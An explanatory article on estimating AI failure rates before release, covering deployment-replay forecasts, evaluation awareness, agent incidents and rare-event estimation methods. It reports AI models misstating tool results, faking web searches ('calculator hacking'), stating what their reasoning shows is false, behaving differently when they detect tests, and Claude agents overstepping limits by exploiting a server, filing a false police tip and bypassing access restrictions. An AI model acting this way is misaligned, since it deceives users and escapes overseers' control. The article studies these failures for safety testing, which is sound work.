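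Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. No model failed on any of the collection's extremism prompts, so its extremism score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without those ties, the collection was right in 7 of 10 cases.

A perfect score on old failures can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the collected prompts about non-violent crime, and GPT-5.4 to none. The researchers' formula for estimating real rates from these scores gave 0.7 unsafe answers per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 11.4, hardly lower than GPT-5.2's, because GPT-5.4 still failed about as often on everything else people asked.

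The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
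| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The rate of misstated tool results tripled, almost exactly as the replay predicted. The replay also predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, would become much rarer. Instead it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

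Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the simplest possible rival, the assumption that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. They scored a forecast p against K occurrences in N answers by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when the predicted rate p equals the observed rate K/N. Errors about common behaviours count more. Deployment Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no evidence that it beats the assumption of no change (p-value = 0.66). Its large success on tool results and large error on false statements nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

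Deployment Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the no-change assumption has to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for every behaviour in that group. Before a release, a developer also does not know which group a behaviour will fall into.

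The forecasts were only partly made in advance. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the replay and registered new forecasts six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two errors that had favoured their method. With these corrections, Deployment Simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts for six of nine behaviours, down from eight.

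To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. The topics then matched real use exactly, so any remaining error had to come from the replay's conditions. Those conditions caused most of the largest errors. The researchers think they have since fixed the main cause, a difference between the software used for replays and the software used for real answers. With perfect replay conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so older conversations were a reasonable substitute for new ones, at least between fairly similar models.

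### A new failure that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking is so far the only test case for whether a replay can reveal an unexpected kind of failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running their automatic search on a replay for that model. They conclude that the method would have revealed it before release.

Williams and colleagues already knew about the behaviour when they ran this test, and it was common. OpenAI describes it as the most frequent form of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence. It shows that a replay can bring out a failure that was absent from the original conversations, but not how often the search would catch a rarer or subtler one.

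For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misalignment. They assumed the search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur about 20 times in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, they could therefore rule out new failures above roughly that rate. They did not test this assumption by planting failures in the conversations, which would have been a natural test.

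### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to detect when it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better in situations it classifies as tests.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also had one monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and another search for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how somebody oversees or grades the model.

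| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

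To see why this counts against contrived tests, let s be the share of test cases that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and b its rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

s·a + (1 − s)·b

Developers want to know b, the rate at which the model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test. If it recognises nearly every case (s close to 1), the result is almost entirely a, its rate when it does recognise a test, and developers learn very little about b however many cases the test includes. Suppose a is zero and b is 1%. A test that the model always recognises would give a rate of zero, while a replay with s = 5% would give 0.95%.

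The 99% to 100% figures overstate the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while working. On the four tests of ability, the monitor never found GPT-5.2 reasoning that it was in an alignment test. The 26.8% for scheming also comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%, compared with below 5% on most of the other scheming tests. Where the model did reason about being tested or graded, this seems to have affected its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, monitors rated the average effect of metagaming on its decisions at 51 in the scheming tests and 73 in the cheating tests, against 0.08 in real conversations.

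Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on staged scenarios that gave it the chance to attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report the full results because the model had often said that it was in a test. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on Anthropic's test of whether a model resorts to blackmail. These scores are weak evidence of how the models would behave in real use if the models recognise the scenario as a test.

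These findings don't count against adversarial search itself. The study did not include optimised attacks, though a string of gibberish at the end of a request would presumably look like a test too. A tester can avoid most of the signs that gave these tests away by starting a search from a real conversation, or by hiding an attack in a realistic document, as GPT-Red did.

### Public conversations as a substitute

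Because outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's makers gave people free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in return for permission to publish their conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write the final answer in 100,000 of these conversations.

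Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations up to three years old, but a regulator could not rely much on a single comparison.

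Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either, and the grader needs it to tell, for example, whether a false statement was a lie. Without the reasoning, the average error for such misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its conversations came from ChatGPT. It also contains little of the work that agents now do with tools, so outsiders testing an agent would need different data.

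### One failure in ten million conversations

Replays share the basic limit of random testing. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations. By the detection formula for random tests, the chance that it appears at least once in a replay of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to replay about 30 million. Expecting the ten appearances assumed in the search for new failures would take 100 million. Yet ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had only one conversation a week, such a failure would occur about 50 times a week.

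OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is a failure rate of 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers sampled roughly 200,000 messages from each of the three earlier models, and a sample of that size would contain one such failure on average. The company says red-teaming and other targeted tests are still necessary to find rarer failures. Statistical methods can extend sampling to rarer failures, but not to those that depend on something absent from old conversations, such as a tool that only the new model has.

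Replayed conversations also leave a gap in testing against deliberate attacks. They include whatever attackers tried on the previous model, but not attacks invented after the new model's release, which may become common within days if they work.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

Failures that reach the public show what all of a developer's tests missed. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

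According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model went through standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also has people red-team its most advanced models and risky new products. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users took part in a trial comparing it with the existing version. The model did well on the standard tests, and the users liked it. Some experts felt something was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

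The user trial sampled real use, so the failure must have appeared in it, probably often, since the public noticed within days. But the trial measured approvals, preferences and usage, and people tend to approve of an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks its training had the same weakness, because the update gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A larger sample with the same measures would only have made the company more confident in the update.

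An attacker told to make the model flatter people would almost certainly have succeeded, but that might not have helped, since a determined person can get flattery from most chat assistants, including the version that OpenAI went back to. The newer version more readily flattered people who had not asked for it. To detect that change, OpenAI needed a sycophancy grader and ordinary conversations on which to compare the two versions, and a replay provides those conversations. Even then, OpenAI might still have missed the change. In 2026, the forecast for GPT-5.4 on the related problem of emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three.

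### Forms and files on real websites

Testing an agent is harder because its mistakes can have consequences during the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact.

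Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, where the model wrote in a form that it might have information about the case. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it as adding, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

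Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists many tests done before the model's release, covering its safety, its behavior as an agent, its alignment and whether it cheats on tasks. These tests did not prevent the false tip, which occurred when the model was run on a large variety of ordinary pages. Nobody had chosen the police page because it was likely to cause trouble.

A red-teamer could have found this failure with an attack, if they had thought of it. Given a copy of a police website and the goal "get the model to file a false report", they would probably have succeeded, because the model needed so little provocation. A hidden instruction on the page might also have produced a false report, but that would have revealed a different fault, that the model obeys planted text. For the link shortener and restricted data cases, the obvious test is to block the easy route to a goal and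 see what the model does, which requires a carefully designed situation but no perturbation.

More serious incidents earlier in the year involved faulty tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude gained access to other organisations' systems in four security exercises. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude tended to disregard or explain away evidence that the systems were real. Evaluation awareness had the opposite effect here, because believing it was in a test made the model more dangerous. Anthropic says it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in tests before earlier releases, so testing had found the tendency but not how far it could go.

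Finding such incidents afterwards also requires a search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of exercises in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents. That scan missed a batch of records that contained the fourth. The company then searched 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found no other cases as serious.

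A replay with realistic but fake tools could expose failures like these without touching anyone's website. Williams and colleagues tried this with 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. A second model made up the response to each command. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This worked for coding inside one company, where the researchers had complete records, but it may be much harder for the open web.

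### An x-ray model at a new hospital

The Covid-19 model that Vandenburgh discusses relied partly on the space above the patient's shoulders, a shortcut that its developers' own test images could not expose. A gradient attack would very probably have changed the model's diagnoses, because it does so for most image classifiers not trained to resist it. The developers would therefore have learned little from a successful attack. The faint pattern of altered pixels would not have shown that the model used the space above the shoulders, and a model that had learned real signs of disease would probably have been vulnerable too. An attack that could only shift or crop the picture would have been more likely to reveal the shortcut. The most direct test would have been to run the model on images from a third hospital. If accuracy had dropped from, say, 95% to 75%, the model would have made about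 25 errors on a hundred of those images instead of five.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In September 2025, some Waymo driverless taxis began driving on too early after stopping correctly. The company later recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

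The system passed 100 million miles of driving in July, according to GovTech. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing by Waymo to the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to an update dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how they predicted other road users' actions, so the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. The miles driven before the update were no evidence about this fault, because the earlier software did not have it.

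Waymo noticed the first case through routine monitoring on 22 September, about a week after the update reached most of the cars. In October, its engineers found out why such events had become more common. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

Because there were no collisions, a simulator search that looks for crashes, like that of Feng and colleagues, would have counted these runs as successes. It could have found the fault only if its definition of failure had included the rule about school buses. With that rule, a search might have been unnecessary, because Waymo could have replayed recorded encounters with school buses using the new software and counted how often the car moved off early. The filing does not mention whether Waymo ran such a test.

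The software fix reached all the cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that schools in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it was dealing with the problem. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator noted most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The fix may still have helped, since the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was six times as long.

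At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No attack on the driving software alone could have revealed this failure, because the assistant made the error. A tester would have had to test the assistants too, for instance by sending them recorded scenes with known answers and counting their mistakes.

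Other faults have continued to appear in ordinary service. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross, which led to another recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed motorway lanes and some had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand. Floods, lane closures and police hand signals are all familiar, and a tester could stage them on a track or in a simulator without searching for them. It is harder to list enough such situations in advance and to check them again after each update.

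## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to sample

OpenAI's replays could detect failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A model that answers billions of queries a day can fail far less often than that and still fail every day. Developers can't replay billions of conversations before each release, but they can estimate such rates in two other ways. They can measure how close each test query came to causing a failure, or sample from an altered test in which failures are more common and then correct for the alteration.

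### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines *elicitation probability* as the chance that a given query produces a particular behaviour. If the model answers each query only once, a query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 usually looks the same as one with a probability of zero. Measuring the elicitation probability distinguishes them.

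The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows. To forecast how far it will rise, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.44 for a probability of 1 in 100,000, −1.93 for 1 in 1,000 and 0.37 for one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the riskiest queries, they assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line,

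ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n queries should be roughly the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds. Putting S = 1/n into the equation gives −ln n = aQ(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints this formula with −b instead of +b, which is a slip. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

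Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries, and the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 100,000. A line through these two points has a = −4.51 and b = −15.62. For 100,000 queries, Q = −(11.51 − 15.62)/(−4.51) = −0.91, which corresponds to a probability of 8%. The printed sign would give 99.8%.

When each probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor, here 0.6. So k is 5 for 100 queries, 3 for 1,000, 1.8 for 10,000 and 1.08 for 100,000. If the tester had taken only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing no failure would have been at least 98%.

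The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard forms as samples grow. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores approach one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail produces the line. They support this assumption with an analogy to the way language models improve during training and the results of their forecasts, but they have no proof that it holds for every behaviour.

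### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries meant to extract it. They divided the queries into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the tested model's token probabilities without sampling any answers.

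For misuse, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries. Some of the other 14% were probably much further off, because the average error was a factor of 16 in a nearly identical setting, which forecast from 1,000 queries to 90,000. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

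Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all the misuse settings, 34% of these forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, which suggests that typical queries don't predict the worst ones well.

The probability of one exact sentence is a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts based on these counts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for the assumption that the highest probability in the test would not rise in a larger set of queries. But the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries, so this was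 a much shorter extrapolation.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

This is the detection formula for random tests, with a separate probability for each query. Forecasts of this total risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 19 on average.

The method also works with queries that nobody designed to cause trouble. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give its AI assistant, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to resist being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a model may behave differently when it can act than its questionnaire answers suggest.

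### False positives and false negatives of optimisation

Developers could instead search directly for prompts that cause a rare behaviour, or train the model to show it. Jones and colleagues argue that such optimisation can mislead, because it can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss others if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before it reaches the best attack.

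Adversarial search can give a false positive by finding a failure that would practically never happen by accident. If a model fails only on one particular string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of drawing that string at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. An attacker who finds the string, however, can send it as often as they like. A strange string can also point to a common fault. Beyer and colleagues found that optimised strings mostly increased the frequency of behaviour that plain repetition also exposed.

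False negatives are a problem for any use of optimisation. When Engstrom and colleagues rotated images, their gradient attack missed many failures that a simple grid of rotations found. A forecast will also miss failures if its test set contains the wrong kind of query. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method rests on assumptions too, and suggest weighing the two approaches against each other.

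Forecasts can also make a search more efficient. In one experiment, a red-teamer with a fixed budget could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better most often. When the highest elicitation probability differed between the options by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

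### When deployed queries differ from test queries

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption by design because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The 86% figure therefore measures how well the line extrapolates to more queries, but not to new kinds of query.

In the worked example, the fitted line implies roughly one failure among 100,000 queries. If one deployed query in 1,000 used a jailbreak invented after the test, and the jailbreak worked half the time, the model would fail about 50 times instead. A better fit to the ten highest scores could not have predicted this, because none of the test queries used the jailbreak.

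Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, much as different users might phrase the same question. For a request asking how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. A typical rewrite changes the probability less, but a test set written in one style could still badly underestimate the risk from users who write in another.

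Angell and colleagues could forecast the worst case when the test set included such variety. They used 30% of the rewrites to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. Holding out all versions of some requests would have been a harder test.

The assumption may be fairly safe for ordinary use. OpenAI's replays suggested that older conversations were a reasonable substitute for new ones, at least between similar models. But that result concerned average rates, and the forecasts depend on the few riskiest queries, which may change more. The assumption is much weaker against attackers, because they adapt their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from live traffic after release, which would help if the risk rises gradually but not if the first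 use of a new attack causes the damage.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models that always choose the most likely next token, so that an input either causes a failure every time or never does. Their aim, which they call *low-probability estimation*, is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

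when random sampling would probably find no failures at all. Here M is the model, D is a stated distribution of inputs, and C is a check that gives 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise.

One reason to estimate these rates is that a model might behave well only when it detects a test. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the work, proposes choosing a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might encounter in use. Testers would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under that distribution. They would need to define catastrophe so strictly that the model could not produce one by accident.

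Wu and Hilton's experiments were far simpler. They used three small transformers and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random hexadecimal characters or random Spanish words, and counted the prediction of a particular next token as the "failure". They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. If a token had a probability of 1 in 10 million, 65,000 random inputs would have only a 0.7% chance of producing it at all.

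Two of their methods use importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues did with their racing tracks. One method changes the odds of each input token separately. The other samples whole inputs in proportion to

p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)

where p(x) is the input's natural probability, M_t(x) is the model's score for the target token, and T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. It replaces one token at a time and uses gradients to choose promising replacements, a procedure adapted from the GCG attack.

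Their other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which can estimate the failure rate without finding an input that fails. Both run the model on random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculate how often the model would output the target token under that distribution. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

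The better method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal values from each run into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusual, and each is independently unusual once in 10,000 runs. The 65,536 runs would include six or seven unusual examples of each part, but almost certainly no run with both. Recombining the parts would still give about the true failure rate of 1 in 100 million.

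The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the average squared error of the logarithm. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
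| Importance sampling, each token separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The methods that searched for failing inputs did best for every model. All the figures make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

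A developer who can estimate the probability of a failure could also train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, the developer might make a failure less likely without finding any input that causes it. Wu and Hilton therefore regard lowering an estimated probability as a generalisation of adversarial training. They argue for this view but did not train a model this way.

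### Whether good estimates are feasible

An importance sampler estimates zero unless it finds at least one failure, which can be as hard as finding a successful attack. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a seemingly random 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

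This favours activation extrapolation, but only when the assumption of randomness or independence is correct. No known method is both fast and accurate for every network. For example, a network could check proposed solutions to a logic puzzle and fail only when given a correct one. A method that always distinguished a failure rate of zero from a tiny positive rate could then tell whether any such puzzle had a solution, and no known algorithm does this efficiently. Useful estimates therefore depend on assumptions that hold for the networks that training produces.

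In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the same methods without the adjustment based on true probabilities. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers' estimates often collapsed to zero. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, apparently because the parts it recombines are not independent. Wu and Hilton had also found that running this method on many more inputs improved its estimates only up to a point.

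Whether overestimating or underestimating is worse depends on the purpose. Someone checking for a catastrophe may prefer estimates that are too high, while someone deciding which of many faults to repair may not. The errors are also hard to measure when probabilities are this low. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" probability estimated from those runs has a standard error of nearly 50% of its value.

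Even a correct estimate can be irrelevant to security, as with the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

### Making the model more likely to fail

Importance sampling can also leave the input unchanged and alter the model. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, and sample answers from that version. If p(y | x) is the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and q(y | x) is the unsafe version's, each harmful answer counts as

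w = p(y | x)/q(y | x)

Suppose that half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and that the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of these. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one failure.

An unsafe model that differs too much from the original produces very uneven weights and unreliable estimates. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust how strongly they change the model. They can also mix the two models' token probabilities, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, they checked the estimates against only 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, which is too few to confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, such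 as their estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

Such low rates matter because comparing models on only a few answers per request can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely tokens. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B when each model gave few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

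Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead. They train a copy of the model towards the failure, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Their method needs only a training signal that increases as the copy gets closer to failing, not the examples of harmful answers that Angell and colleagues need to tune their unsafe model.

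The main danger is that the copy learns one easy way to fail and neglects others. The estimate will then usually be too low, as with the self-driving agent that crashed on chicanes its predictor had scored as low-risk. The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included, at estimating how often particular tokens appear when their probabilities are between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. The tests used models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probabilities the researchers could establish independently. Harmful behaviour by a large agent would be harder to define and to check.

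Another option is to sample from a weighted ensemble of answers without building a second model. Dorman and colleagues repeatedly change parts of complete answers, favouring changes that raise a score. In a comparison of methods by Yang and colleagues, this one found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Small changes to an answer may never reach a failure that looks nothing like the answers around it.

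### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Outside testers usually can't alter a model or read its probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures from prompts and answers alone. They looked at answers that were far too long and answers that repeated themselves, both of which waste computing power. Their method divides a rare failure F into stages of increasing severity:

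P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts, keeps the ten that produce the longest answers, and varies them until there are again 100 prompts, all with answers at least as long as the shortest of the ten. After three rounds of this, 30 of the final 100 answers are long enough to count as failures. The estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. This takes roughly 400 runs, whereas random testing would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The estimate will be wrong unless the variations follow the original distribution of prompts within each stage.

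Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 runs and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, which they built by using another language model to turn random numbers into tokens. Choosing a different helper model changed the estimated rates. They say the figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the failures occur in deployment.

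Stages also require a measure of progress towards the failure. Length is one such measure, since an answer of 2,000 tokens is closer to the limit than one of 200. But an agent either deletes an important database or doesn't, and its earlier actions may give little indication of how close it came. Parulekar and Liu apply stages to a model's internal activity, where they can measure how close the target token's score is to the highest score. Their method reduced the problem of zero estimates, but the internal states it reaches may not correspond to any text that a user could enter.

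### Turning a search into an estimate

The methods differ mainly in what they vary and what access they need:

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries from a stated source | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | Forecasts for up to 900 times as many queries as in the test |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Random tokens in the input | Weights and gradients | Rates down to 1 in a billion from about 65,000 runs |
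| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Weights, and training of a copy | Over 800 times as efficient for the rarest token events |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activity | Weights and internal values | Fewer zero estimates than importance sampling |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Answers only | Estimates from as few as 200 runs |

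All of these methods except the forecasts of Jones and colleagues search for failures in some way. They use the search to propose examples and probability theory to weight them. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights. The false positives that concern Jones and colleagues then get almost no weight, as with far-fetched manoeuvres in the traffic simulator of Feng and colleagues. False negatives remain, because a tester cannot weight failures that the search never finds.

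Calculating the weights is often the difficult part. A human red-teamer can find a prompt that causes a failure, but nobody knows the probability that an ordinary user will send it. Angell et al. and Yang et al. avoid the problem by fixing the prompt, so they need only the two models' probabilities for each answer. Wu and Hilton, and Eshra et al., avoid it by defining the input distribution themselves.

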